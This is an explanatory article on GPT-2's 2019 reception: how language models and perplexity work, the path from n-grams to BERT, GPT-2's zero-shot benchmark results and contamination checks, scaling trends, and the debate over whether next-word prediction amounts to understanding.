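# How GPT-2 was received in 2019 as evidence of progress toward general language ability

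## What was GPT-2, and what did language models do before it?

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to the next word of a text. OpenAI, a research laboratory in San Francisco, announced it on 14 February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts, and OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the model wrote coherent paragraphs and could also, in a rudimentary way, answer questions about a passage, summarize articles and translate, without being trained for any of those tasks. OpenAI released only a much smaller version, citing the risk of misuse.

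Some researchers expected a program that predicts words to be able to translate. The reason isn't obvious without knowing what a language model computes and what people had used such models for.

### Predicting the next word

A language model can score a whole passage as well as a single word, because of the chain rule of probability. For a text x that consists of the words w₁, w₂, …, wₙ:

p(x) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × p(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

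The vertical bar means "given". So the probability of "the dog barked" is the probability that a text opens with "the", times the probability that "dog" comes after "the", times the probability that "barked" comes after "the dog". With invented figures of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.02, the product is 0.00001. (In practice the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

The program can use the same probabilities to generate text. Given the opening "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), it picks the next word at random, weighted by the probabilities, perhaps "blue" or "clear". It then adds that word to the text, computes new probabilities and picks again.

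Researchers grade language models by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about each word of a text that it did not see in training. The formula takes the probability of the whole text, inverts it, and corrects for the number of words N:

perplexity = p(x)^(−1/N)

Suppose a model gives every word of a four-word sentence a probability of 1/8. The sentence then has a probability of (1/8)⁴, or 1/4096, and its perplexity is the fourth root of 4096, which is 8. This means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 8 equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, and 1 is perfect prediction. Perplexity depends on the probabilities the model assigns, not just on the number of possible words. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a language with three words, red, green and blue. A model that gives each word a probability of 1/3 has a perplexity of 3 on any text. One that gives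 "red" 0.8 and the others 0.1 each has a perplexity of only 1.89 on "red red red red blue".

Language models with lower perplexity usually lead to better translation and speech recognition, but not always, so Jurafsky and Martin advise checking performance on the real task. Much of the argument over GPT-2 is about how well perplexity predicts performance on other tasks.

The simplest language models are tables of counts. An n-gram model estimates the next word from how often each word followed the previous one, two or three words in a body of text. On a test set from the *Wall Street Journal*, a model that ignored context had a perplexity of 962, compared with 170 for a model that looked back one word and 109 for one that looked back two. Text from such models makes sense for a few words but not for much longer. A model that looked back two words, trained on Shakespeare's works, produced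 "This shall forbid it should be branded, if renown made it empty."

Using more of the preceding words doesn't fix this, because most longer sequences never appear in the training text. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words, but his vocabulary allows about 7 × 10¹⁷ four-word sequences. A four-word model trained on his works has only seven possible next words after "It cannot be", and it ends up copying lines from the plays.

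Language models built from word counts mostly worked as parts of other systems, and people didn't expect them to answer questions. A speech recognizer could use one to choose "I will be back soonish" over "I will be bassoon dish", and a spelling corrector could use one to change "Their are two midterms" to "There are two midterms".

Neural language models replace the table with a network, which can give sensible probabilities to sequences that never appeared in its training text. For years the leading networks were recurrent, meaning they read a text one word at a time and carried a running summary forward. This made training slow, because each step had to wait for the one before, and it made connections between distant words hard to learn.

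*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed the transformer, which drops the running summary. At each position, a transformer computes a weight for every other position and mixes in information from each according to its weight. A transformer that predicts the next word may look only at earlier positions. Information can pass between two words in a single step, however far apart they are, and the hardware can process all positions at once. Vaswani and colleagues trained a basic translation model in 12 hours on eight graphics chips. Their larger model, trained for three and a half days, beat the best earlier results on English-to-German translation. For GPT-2, the speed probably mattered as much as the quality, because it made far larger models practical to train.

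### From one model per task to pretraining

At the start of 2018, a researcher who wanted a program to answer questions about a paragraph collected examples with the right answers marked, designed a network for that task and trained it on the examples. Each new task required its own dataset and network. The standard question-answering dataset, SQuAD, contained more than 100,000 question-and-answer pairs that people had written for the purpose.

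Such systems commonly shared only a set of word vectors, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. These filled only the first layer of the network. In The Gradient's *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived* (2018), Sebastian Ruder wrote that they usually improved results by two or three percentage points on tasks with little data, and compared the method to starting an image recognizer with knowledge only of edges.

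In pretraining, researchers train a model on a large body of general text before they train it for any particular task. The model learns by predicting the next word, and the text itself supplies the correct answer, so no one has to label it. Ruder argued that next-word prediction suits this purpose because doing it well takes more than grammar. To continue "The service was poor, but the food was", a model has to reflect that "but" signals a contrast, which makes praise more likely than complaint. Several groups reported results from this approach that year.

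Peters, Neumann and colleagues introduced ELMo in *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018). Researchers still trained a separate network for each task, but its input now included the internal states of a pretrained language model run over each sentence. Adding ELMo improved the best known result on all six tasks tested, and on SQuAD it raised a strong existing system's score from 81.1 to 85.8 out of 100.

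Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, pretrained a language model on 103 million words of Wikipedia. Instead of using a separate network for the target task, they fine-tuned the language model, which means they continued training its parameters on examples of that task. With 100 labelled film reviews, their method, ULMFiT, performed as well as a model trained from scratch on ten times as many. When ULMFiT was also given 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched a model trained from scratch on a hundred times as many labelled examples, which is the better-known result.

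Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GPT, now called GPT-1, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. It combined fine-tuning with the transformer. They pretrained the model on the plain text of more than 7,000 unpublished books, then fine-tuned it on each task, and it set new records on 9 of 12 datasets. They also tested how much each part of the method contributed, and pretraining mattered more than the transformer. Without pretraining, the average score across eight tasks fell from 74.7 to 59.9. With a recurrent network in place of the transformer, it fell to 69.1.

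In October 2018 a Google team improved on these results. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, objected that GPT-1 reads only from left to right, so its representation of a word ignores the words after it. They hid 15% of the tokens in each passage and trained a transformer to restore them from the words on both sides. The smaller BERT, with 110 million parameters, was deliberately the same size as GPT-1 and had nearly the same design, except that it read in both directions. It averaged 79.6 on eight language-understanding tasks, against 75.1 for GPT-1, and a larger version with 340 million parameters averaged 82.1. Each task still needed its own fine-tuned copy of the network and its own labelled examples.

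By the end of 2018 the field had agreed on a method, and models that used it did better on the usual tests when they read the words on both sides, as BERT did, than when they read only from left to right, as GPT did. But a model that relies on words to the right is awkward to use for writing text, because those words don't exist yet.

### What GPT-2 changed

GPT-2's design was hardly new. OpenAI called it "a direct scale-up of GPT", with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the data. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues list a few technical changes. They moved a normalization step, enlarged the vocabulary, and doubled the amount of text the model can take into account from 512 to 1,024 tokens. They trained models of four sizes. The smallest matched GPT-1 in size, and the next matched the larger version of BERT. The name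 GPT-2 belonged to the largest, which had about thirteen times the parameters of GPT-1.

Radford, Wu and colleagues described existing systems as "narrow experts rather than competent generalists" and blamed training on one task at a time. A single-task system estimates p(output | input), while a general system should estimate p(output | input, task), so that it can summarize or translate the same passage depending on the request. Earlier work had built the task into the network's structure or the training procedure. The GPT-2 team instead relied on the fact that language can state the task. For example, a language model can learn to predict a text made up of "translate to French", an English sentence and then its French version.

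They argued that plain prediction might be enough. Suppose the training text contains sequences like that one. A conventional translation system is scored only on how well it predicts the French part, while a language model is scored on every word, including the French. A model that predicts the whole text as well as possible must therefore also predict the French as well as possible, so the ideal language model for that text is also an ideal translator of it.

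That reasoning is sound for an ideal model, but real models fall well short of the ideal. In preliminary experiments on neatly formatted text, Radford, Wu and colleagues found that large models did learn several tasks this way, but much more slowly than models trained directly on them. Ordinary web pages are messier, and the tasks appear there only in passing, as when an article quotes a French remark and then explains it in English. The team speculated that a large enough model would still learn tasks from such text.

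OpenAI's researchers tested GPT-2 zero-shot, meaning without training it on the task being tested. For example, to get a summary, they added "TL;DR:" after an article and had the model keep writing. In some tests they also put a few worked examples in the prompt (the text the model continues), but they never changed the model's parameters.

| System | Pretraining text | What a new task requires |
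|---|---|---|
| ELMo | About 30 million sentences | A separate network, trained on labelled examples, that takes ELMo's output |
| ULMFiT | 103 million words of Wikipedia | Fine-tuning on the task's text and labels |
| GPT-1 | Over 7,000 books | Fine-tuning on labelled examples |
| BERT | About 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia | Fine-tuning on labelled examples, one copy per task |
| GPT-2 | 8 million web pages | A prompt |

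Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues had already tried GPT-1 on four kinds of task without fine-tuning. To judge whether a film review was favourable, they added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative". They reported that scores on these improvised tests rose steadily as pretraining went on. This was a side analysis in 2018, meant to explain why fine-tuning worked, but testing without fine-tuning became the main experiment for GPT-2.

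The change in testing also made GPT-2 hard to compare with its rivals. Hugh Zhang, in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), pointed out that OpenAI had not fine-tuned the model, so nobody could tell whether it beat BERT on the tasks researchers cared about. The GPT-2 team acknowledged that they did not know whether extra size and data would make up for processing text in only one direction.

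### General language ability, timelines and updates

Whether GPT-2 was a step toward general language ability depends on what that phrase means. Here it means both doing new language tasks on request and having an understanding that holds up under questioning. BERT scored very well on tasks it had been trained on, but it could not take on a new one on request. A program could also respond to any request without understanding its answers.

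Language understanding is hard to test. In a standard test called natural language inference, a program reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Ruder reported a finding that a model can classify about 67% of the cases in a popular dataset correctly without looking at the first sentence, because the people who wrote the examples tended to use negations for contradictions and to leave out details such as gender or number for implications. A program can therefore score well by learning these habits, without understanding the sentences. Asking follow-up questions, or rewording the examples in ways that should not change the answer, gives a better idea of what it can do. Ruder was enthusiastic about pretraining, but he called next-word prediction "only a proxy to true language understanding" and thought most common sense was hard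 to learn from text alone.

General language ability is also narrower than human-level AI, which would match people across most tasks, including many that involve no text. Some observers in 2019 changed their estimates of when human-level AI would arrive based on progress in general language ability.

A timeline is a person's or group's set of probabilities for when human-level AI will arrive, though usage varies. Ben Pace, on the forum LessWrong, uses the word for forecasts of all sorts of AI milestones, and Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, uses it for the wait until AI transforms the world. Ord warns that people use terms such as artificial general intelligence (AGI) so differently that their dates are hard to compare. A single year is usually the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is more likely than not. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*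 objects to using the average instead because it is undefined for anyone who thinks AGI might never come.

A timeline can give probabilities instead of predicting a year. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, gives a central estimate of about 8% for AGI by the end of 2036, with other plausible assumptions giving 1% to 18%. Davidson reached these figures partly by counting the failure to build AGI through 2020 as evidence about how hard it is.

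An update is a change in one's probabilities in response to evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its proper size. The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For example, someone in early 2019 might have given human-level AI by 2040 a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. If they judged a result like GPT-2 to be twice as likely in a world where human-level AI comes by then as in one where it doesn't, their odds would become 2 to 4 and their probability 33%. If they thought next-word predictors would have reached this point either way, their probability would stay at 20%, however good the samples were.

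## What did GPT-2's test results show in February 2019?

GPT-2 set records on tests of next-word prediction, the only task OpenAI had trained it to do. On practical tasks that OpenAI had not trained it for, its scores ranged from respectable to nearly useless. How much each result should count depends on how the researchers ran the tests and what they compared the model with.

### WebText and the four models

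Radford and colleagues wanted text on as many subjects and in as many styles as possible, so that it would contain examples of many different tasks. Much of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, was unintelligible, so they instead used pages that people had already picked out. They gathered links posted on Reddit, a discussion site, and kept the 45 million that had at least 3 karma, Reddit's score for approval from other users. After extracting the text, removing duplicates and cleaning up, they had slightly more than 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes, which they named WebText.

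WebText has no links from after December 2017. The team removed Wikipedia because many language tests draw on it. They also removed pages in languages other than English, which matters for the translation results below.

OpenAI trained four models on this text, with 117, 345, 762 and 1,542 million parameters. The models differ mainly in the number of layers, or successive rounds of processing, which rises from 12 to 48. In August 2019 OpenAI's *GPT-2 6 month follow up* listed the same models at 124, 355, 774 and 1,558 million parameters. OpenAI explained in its code repository that the original counts were wrong. The smallest model therefore appears as both "117M" and "124M" in writing from that year.

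### Learning a task from prediction alone

The GPT-2 team's hope rested on the argument that an ideal language model is also an ideal translator. The chain rule makes this exact. It splits the probability of a text that consists of a request, an English sentence and its French version into three parts. In logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

log p(text) = log p(request) + log p(English | request) + log p(French | request, English)

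Training a translation system raises only the last term, while training a language model raises the whole sum. The sum reaches its maximum only when every term does. This is what Radford and colleagues meant when they said the two objectives share a global minimum, the lowest error any model could reach.

Real models fall short of that minimum, so improving on one of the two objectives may not improve the other. A model with a limited number of parameters can often reduce its total error more by getting better at ordinary English than at French, because it sees so much more English. The team ran a language detector on WebText and found only about 10 megabytes of French, roughly one part in 4,000. Radford and colleagues acknowledged that the problem was whether training could get close enough to the minimum in practice.

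WebText did contain natural demonstrations of translation, though. On one page, the writer quotes a French saying, "Je ne suis pas un imbecile", and adds "I'm not a fool" in brackets. On another, a Canadian politician's remark appears in French, followed by "which translates as" and the English.

### Tests of next-word prediction

OpenAI tested GPT-2 on eight standard language modeling datasets without training it on any of them, and it beat the best earlier result on seven. The table shows most of these, plus the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense. The human scores are the ones OpenAI published with GPT-2's results.

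| Test | Measure | GPT-2 | Best earlier result | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Accuracy | 63.24% | 59.23% | Over 95% |
| Winograd Schema Challenge | Accuracy | 70.70% | 63.7% | Over 92% |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | Accuracy | 93.30% | 85.7% | 96% |
| Children's Book Test, names | Accuracy | 89.05% | 82.3% | 92% |
| Penn Treebank | Perplexity (lower is better) | 35.76 | 46.54 | Unknown |
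| WikiText-2 | Perplexity | 18.34 | 39.14 | Unknown |
| WikiText-103 | Perplexity | 17.48 | 18.3 | Unknown |
| One Billion Word | Perplexity | 42.16 | 21.8 | Unknown |

GPT-2 improved most on previous records for the smallest datasets, Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, which have only 1 to 2 million tokens of training text. Models were usually trained on the dataset's own text, but GPT-2 was trained on 40 gigabytes of other text. These records mostly show that a lot of general text can make up for having no training text from the dataset itself, which was a new finding.

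GPT-2 narrowly beat the record on WikiText-103, but the result may have depended on how the researchers prepared the text. Old datasets contain oddities, such as punctuation split off from words, that GPT-2 had rarely seen. The researchers wrote small programs to undo them, which lowered its perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points, more than the 0.8 points by which it beat the record.

GPT-2 fell short of the previous best result on only one dataset, One Billion Word, and by a wide margin. Radford and colleagues thought this dataset put GPT-2 at a disadvantage because it is the largest of the datasets and because its creators shuffled the sentences, so a model can't use earlier sentences as clues.

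Other researchers reproduced much of this. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University rebuilt the dataset from Reddit links, guessing at the cleaning steps OpenAI had not published, and trained their own model with 1.5 billion parameters. They reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets, so GPT-2's skill at prediction did not come from some peculiarity of OpenAI's dataset.

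#### LAMBADA

LAMBADA tests understanding more directly than a perplexity score does. Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, took passages from unpublished novels and hid the last word. In one, a narrator leaves a stifling kitchen, sits in the shade, eats toast and fruit, and finds even the water tasty. The passage ends "It almost made up for the lack of", and the missing word is "coffee". GPT-2 answered "food", which fits the sentence but makes no sense after a description of breakfast.

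Paperno and colleagues first threw out passages whose last word simple language models could easily predict. To make sure that the earlier sentences mattered, they then had people guess the last word of each remaining passage. They kept a passage only if two people in a row got the word right after reading the whole text and ten others, with three guesses each, failed after reading only the last sentence. About one in 25 passages met both conditions. In 2016, none of the language models they tested got more than 0.1% of the words right, while picking a random capitalized word from the passage got 7.3% right, because so many of the answers are names.

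LAMBADA's selection of passages exaggerates the gap between people and machines. The test includes only passages that people could solve, which helps explain a human score above 95%, and "The LAMBADA Dataset" notes that standard language models were "bound to fail on it by design". GPT-2 still got most of the passages right.

The 63.24% also depended on a filter that the researchers added to block very common words. Without it, GPT-2 scored 52.66%, which was below the record of 59.23% but far above the 19% of the best earlier language model that Radford and colleagues cited. Most of its mistakes without the filter were words that could come next but couldn't end the sentence, and nothing in the prompt indicated that the sentence was about to end. The system that held the record also benefited from a restriction, since its developers allowed it to answer only with words from the passage. I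 think comparing the two systems is fair, but the jump from 19% to 52.66% is more telling.

#### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Each question in the Winograd Schema Challenge asks what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large", "it" is the trophy. If "large" is changed to "small", "it" is the suitcase. Researchers test a language model by replacing the pronoun with each candidate and checking which version the model gives the higher probability. GPT-2 got both trophy sentences right.

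The test has only 273 questions. GPT-2 answered 193 correctly (70.70%), compared with 174 for the previous record and about 137 expected from guessing. With so few questions, luck alone can easily move a score by 5 percentage points in either direction.

Radford and colleagues pointed readers to a critique of the test, *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018), in which Trichelair, Emami and colleagues judged that word association gives away the answer to 13.5% of the questions. In "I'm sure that my map will show this building; it is very famous", for example, "it" can be matched to the building because buildings are more likely to be famous than maps. In a revised version, they tested the second-largest GPT-2 model, which scored 91.9% on those questions and 65.7% on the rest.

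They also swapped the two candidates wherever the sentence still made sense, such as Emma and Janie in a sentence about passing a ball. The swap also changes the right answer. On these 131 questions, the model's accuracy fell from 67.94% to 61.83% after the swap, and it changed its answer only 63% of the time. So the model did better than chance on questions without an easy clue, but part of its score depended on the particular names and nouns in the sentence.

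### Did GPT-2 memorize the answers?

GPT-2's training data, the 8 million web pages in WebText, may have included text from the tests. To check, Radford and colleagues calculated the percentage of eight-word runs in each test set that also appeared in WebText. For the common language modeling datasets, the overlap was 1% to 6%, with an average of 3.2%. The same test sets had a higher average overlap, 5.9%, with their own official training sets.

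Overlap between the tests and WebText, GPT-2's training data, had a small effect on scores. When the team dropped every LAMBADA passage with any overlap, accuracy fell from 63.2% to 62.9%. In CoQA, a test of reading comprehension, about 15% of the news articles were already in WebText. GPT-2 scored about 3 points higher on those, which added between 0.5 and 1 point to its overall score. Only one Winograd question appeared in WebText in a context that gave away the answer.

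GPT-2 could recite text from its training data, WebText. Given the opening of the Gettysburg Address, which appears there about 40 times, it reproduced the speech when the researchers had it choose the most likely word each time. When they had it choose at random in proportion to the probabilities, it followed the speech for a while and usually drifted away within 100 to 200 tokens. But its writing generally repeated less of WebText than real new articles did. Most samples shared less than 1% of their eight-word runs with WebText, while the median for real articles was 2.6%.

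Counting matching eight-word sequences detects copied text but misses paraphrases. Emami, Trischler and colleagues (2020) used a looser measure in *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks*. For a question about a man who couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy, they searched for sentences with "couldn't lift" and "was so heavy" close together, and found many. BERT scored 79.2% on the Winograd questions with such a match and 69.5% on the others. Across their tests, the difference ranged from 3 to 10 percentage points.

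They didn't test GPT-2, but one of their models, RoBERTa, had trained partly on the public reconstruction of WebText, and 252 of the 273 questions had a match somewhere in its training text. Exact copies of a question gave no clear benefit, because a copy leaves the pronoun just as ambiguous. Having read about some other heavy thing that someone couldn't lift did seem to help. It is debatable whether that counts as memorization, since people also learn from examples that heavy things are hard to lift. Either way, the eight-word check could not rule out a good deal of help from similar sentences.

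### Tasks without training

The GPT-2 team then tried four practical tasks for which specialized systems already existed. GPT-2 did best on reading comprehension. In the CoQA test, the model reads a passage and a conversation about it, then answers the next question. Answers are graded by F1, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how closely their words match those of human answers. GPT-2 scored 55. *CoQA* (2018), which introduced the test, reported a human score of 88.8, and a system based on BERT was close to that.

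OpenAI's paper stressed that GPT-2's score of 55 matched or beat three of the four original baseline systems, which had trained on more than 127,000 questions and answers. That's true, but one of the three, DrQA, scored 54.7 on the same questions, according to *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC* (2018), which lists 66.2 for the strongest baseline. Radford and colleagues also found that GPT-2 often used simple tricks, such as answering any "who" question with a name from the passage. It could also stray from the passage. Given a text stating that a woman lived in Sweden, it answered "Stockholm" when asked where she lived.

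Summaries were much worse. The team had GPT-2 write 100 tokens after each news article and its "TL;DR:" prompt, and kept the first three sentences. They scored these with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person:

| Method | Average ROUGE score |
|---|---|
| Best specialized system | 32.75 |
| First three sentences of the article | 31.55 |
| GPT-2 with "TL;DR:" | 21.40 |
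| Three random sentences from the article | 20.98 |
| GPT-2 without "TL;DR:" | 15.03 |

GPT-2's summaries scored barely higher than sentences picked at random. They read like summaries but mixed up details such as how many cars were in a crash, or whether a logo was on a hat or a shirt. The last row gives the team's argument more support. Removing "TL;DR:" lowered the score by 6.4 points, so the model was responding to the request, even though it did the task badly.

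To test translation, the team prompted GPT-2 with several pairs of English and French sentences, followed by a new sentence to translate. They scored the results with BLEU, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by the short runs of words it shares with a human translation. GPT-2 scored 5 from English to French, slightly worse than replacing each word using a bilingual word list. It scored 11.5 from French to English, better than several earlier systems that had also learned without translated examples, but the best system of that kind scored 33.5.

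The team attributed the better result, in translating from French to English, to GPT-2's strong command of English. In one French sentence, a man explained that free hernia surgery would allow him to work again. GPT-2's version has "the operation gratuity he had been promised" and ends with the man unable to travel. It seems to have taken *gratuite* (free) for "gratuity" and *travailler* (to work) for "travel", and written a smooth English sentence around them. Even so, the result surprised the researchers, because earlier systems of this kind had typically learned from about 500 times as much French.

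The last task was answering factual questions from memory. On Natural Questions, which consists of questions people had typed into a search engine, GPT-2 gave exactly the right answer 4.1% of the time. Systems that could look things up got 30% to 50%. Radford, who had considered himself good at trivia, tried 100 of the questions under the same conditions and reported getting 17 right, later corrected to 14.

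The probability GPT-2 assigned to an answer gave some indication of whether it was correct. On the 1% of questions where that probability was highest, GPT-2 was right 63.1% of the time. Among its 30 most confident answers, 22 were correct, including Charles Darwin for the author of *On the Origin of Species*. The wrong answers included California as the largest US state by land area, Montana as the state on Montana's western border, and Janet Yellen, who had chaired the Federal Reserve, as the person who appoints its chair. All three were the right type of answer and closely associated with the words in the question.

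Radford and colleagues described GPT-2's performance as "still far from use-able" in practice, and said there were undoubtedly many tasks on which it would do no better than chance.

### The samples

Most people who heard about GPT-2 saw its writing rather than its scores. OpenAI's announcement included eight samples and stated how many attempts each had taken. The best known, a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, took 10 tries. A speech by a resurrected John F. Kennedy and a rant against recycling took 25 each. Three samples came on the first try, including a battle scene with characters from *The Lord of the Rings*.

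OpenAI admitted in a footnote that it had chosen the samples by hand, though it believed they were "not too unrepresentative". It estimated that GPT-2 produced reasonable text about half the time on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, and could do poorly on technical or obscure ones. OpenAI didn't explain how it judged a sample reasonable, so that figure is only a rough impression.

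The company also listed typical failures. The text could become repetitive, change subject for no reason, or describe impossible things, such as fires burning under water. Even the chosen samples contain such errors. The unicorns are named after their "distinctive horn" but have four horns in the next sentence. In the battle scene, Gimli is "in the thick of the battle but hadn't taken part in it".

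The paper's appendix includes unselected samples in which the smallest and largest models continue the same text. After a passage about Muslim Spain, the smallest model placed the Spanish Empire in the 9th century BC. GPT-2, the largest, stayed on the subject, describing the Christian reconquest and correctly making Granada the last Muslim state in Spain, but it put the Battle of Poitiers in 1189, more than four centuries late. In another sample, it wrote that an army captain was born "in 1829 during the Revolution". The larger model was clearly better at keeping to a topic but less clearly better at getting facts right, and a reader who didn't know the history could easily have missed the mistakes.

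### The trend with size

Because the four models shared a design and a dataset, the team could see what size alone did. These are their results on LAMBADA. The last column divides each gain in accuracy by the number of times the model doubled in size:

| Parameters (millions) | Accuracy | Perplexity | Points gained per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 | 45.99% | 35.13 | |
| 345 | 55.48% | 15.60 | 6.1 |
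| 762 | 60.12% | 10.87 | 4.1 |
| 1,542 | 63.24% | 8.63 | 3.1 |

An optimist could point out that every increase in size helped, and that the researchers had needed no new ideas to go from well below the old record to above it. There was also reason to expect further gains, because all four models still underfit WebText, meaning that they had not learned everything they could from it. They did about as well on new pages as on pages they had trained on, and their predictions were still improving when training stopped. On Natural Questions, the smallest model did no better than a program that always gave the most common answer for each type of question, which got about 1% right. The largest model got 5.3 times as many right as the smallest, which suggested that some abilities would appear only in larger models. OpenAI expected scores to keep rising with more computing power and data.

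The same table also gave grounds for pessimism. Radford and colleagues described the improvement across tasks as log-linear, which means that each doubling of model size adds about the same amount, but on LAMBADA each doubling added less than the one before. At the table's average rate, matching people on LAMBADA would take about seven more doublings, or a model over 100 times as large. At the most recent rate, it would take more than ten, or a model over 1,000 times as large, even if the gains stopped shrinking. On the common nouns of the Children's Book Test, the largest model scored 93.30%, slightly below the 93.45% of the model half its size. On Natural Questions, the largest model answered about five times as many questions correctly as the smallest, but still only 4.1% of them.

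## Why did some observers see a step toward general intelligence?

The people who saw GPT-2 as a step toward general intelligence were struck that a next-word predictor could answer questions or translate at all, and weren't relying on its scores on practical tasks. Some concluded that predicting text requires a model of the world. Others thought the brain works in much the same way, or that most human talk is no deeper than GPT-2's. A few cared less about understanding and thought a good enough imitation of human writing would be useful in itself.

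### Does predicting text require understanding it?

OpenAI cautiously claimed in its announcement that tasks like translation and summarization could benefit from training on plain text, given enough text and computing power. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, went further in a March 2019 lecture, saying that if a machine like GPT-2 could predict the next word perfectly, that would be "the equivalent of understanding" (quoted in Seabrook, 2019, *The Next Word*, The New Yorker).

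When Seabrook asked about the remark, Sutskever said he had used "understanding" informally, because nobody really knows what it means for a system to understand something. He meant that a system ought to understand if it predicts well enough, and will understand only partly if it predicts less well.

The idea is easiest to see in texts where the next word depends on a fact or calculation. A program has to add up the prices to predict the last line of a grocery receipt. It has to notice that the narrator has had toast and fruit but no coffee to finish the LAMBADA passage about breakfast. No program could guess every word, since writers often have several good choices, so "perfect" prediction means giving each possible word the best probability that the text so far allows.

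Gary Marcus, a scientist who holds that intelligence depends on innate structure, called Sutskever's claim "fundamentally misguided" in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient. He agreed that people predict as they read, and process "blue" faster after "the sky is". But people also understand sentences they didn't expect. Shakespeare's audience probably didn't expect him to compare someone to a summer's day, but they could still understand him.

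Marcus held that comprehension means working out what has happened and keeping track of the people and objects involved. When he had GPT-2 count trophies on a table, it put a number after "the total number is", as it should, but got the number wrong.

I don't think either example refutes Sutskever. He claimed that nothing could predict perfectly without understanding, and the Shakespeare example shows only that people can understand without predicting. The trophies show that GPT-2 was far from perfect prediction, which he hadn't denied. A perfect predictor would get the count right, because people who write about adding a third trophy to two usually go on to write "three".

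Two other objections are harder to answer. *Does GPT-2 Understand Anything?*, a forum post, pointed out that GPT-2 has no senses, so it could at best understand things the way people do from reading about them. Even that understanding would be more limited than a person's, because words remind human readers of things they have seen and felt. A perfect predictor could write convincingly about the taste of coffee without having tasted it.

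The psycholinguist Steven Pinker made the other objection after Seabrook sent him some of GPT-2's prose. Speakers put a meaning they intend to communicate into words, and listeners work back from the words to the meaning and intention, but GPT-2 only goes from words to more words. One could reply that the best way to predict what someone will write is to work out what they are trying to say, so a perfect predictor would have to represent meanings and intentions. But those would be other people's intentions, and the program would have none of its own. Whether that counts as understanding depends partly on the definition.

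### How close can training get?

Even if perfect prediction implies understanding, training may not get anywhere near perfect prediction. The writer Gwern Branwen addressed both issues in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), published after the release of GPT-2's successor, GPT-3. Branwen went through what a language model learns during training and estimated how much prediction error remains at each stage.

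The unit is the bit, which is the base-2 logarithm of perplexity. A perplexity of 8, for example, is 3 bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Branwen's figures are per character, not per word:

| What the model has learned | Error left (bits per character) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| How common each letter is, and how often spaces occur | About 5 |
| Which words exist, plus punctuation and plurals | 3–4 |
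| Which words tend to appear together | Under 3 |
| How to write sentences that mean something | About 2 |
| How to sound human for a few sentences | 1–2 |
| As much as a person guessing the next character | About 0.7 |

Most of the improvement in a model's prediction score comes early, from learning things that have little to do with intelligence. The errors that remain matter far more to a reader but hardly affect the score. Branwen gives the example of "Janelle ate some ice cream, because he likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that picks "he" or "she" at random loses one bit on that word. The sentence has about 73 characters, so the loss is less than 0.014 bits per character. Bigger mistakes can affect the score even less. If someone is alive in a story and described as dead ten sentences later, the error averages out to less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

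Branwen concluded that eliminating the last fraction of a bit of prediction error would require most of what people mean by intelligence, including common sense, an understanding of cause and effect, and the ability to guess what other people are thinking. A model that writes that ice cream will "melt" in a freezer, for example, still lacks some of that understanding.

The argument also depends on networks learning the rules behind a text, not just memorizing examples. Branwen argues that networks are "lazy" and will memorize for as long as that works. A network can store thousands of sums in the space it would need to learn how to add. But a huge collection of web pages contains more sums than the network could store, so at some point learning to add takes less space than memorizing them. On this view, a small model trained on a small dataset will look like a shallow pattern matcher, but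 a much larger model with the same design may not.

Branwen had doubted this argument for years because, though "logically impeccable", it felt like a magic trick. Computer scientists know of many procedures that would solve any problem in theory but would need a computer bigger than the universe, and prediction could have been another. Learning to reason from text might have required more text than exists, or far larger models than anyone could build. The network's design might have been unable to represent abstract ideas. Or the network might have gone on collecting facts and phrases forever, because those kept lowering its error a little.

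GPT-3's results changed Branwen's mind, but even then Branwen knew of nobody who had made a numerical prediction of when the new abilities would appear, or who could say what a further drop in error would bring.

The human figure in the last row is also a problem. It comes from experiments like Claude Shannon's in 1951, in which people guessed a text letter by letter. Shannon estimated between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. GPT-2's perplexity on WikiText-103 was 17.48 per word, or about 4.1 bits, which is roughly 0.7 or 0.8 bits per character at five or six characters per word, counting the space. By this rough measure, GPT-2 was already about as good at guessing text as the people in those experiments, though it still made errors such as giving a unicorn four horns.

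The comparison is loose because the texts and conditions differed. But GPT-2 was trained on 8 million web pages, and it could make up for weak reasoning with a larger store of names, phrases and facts than any person has. It would therefore have to do as well as a person on every passage, including the few that require reasoning, rather than just match people's average error. Branwen worded the claim this way.

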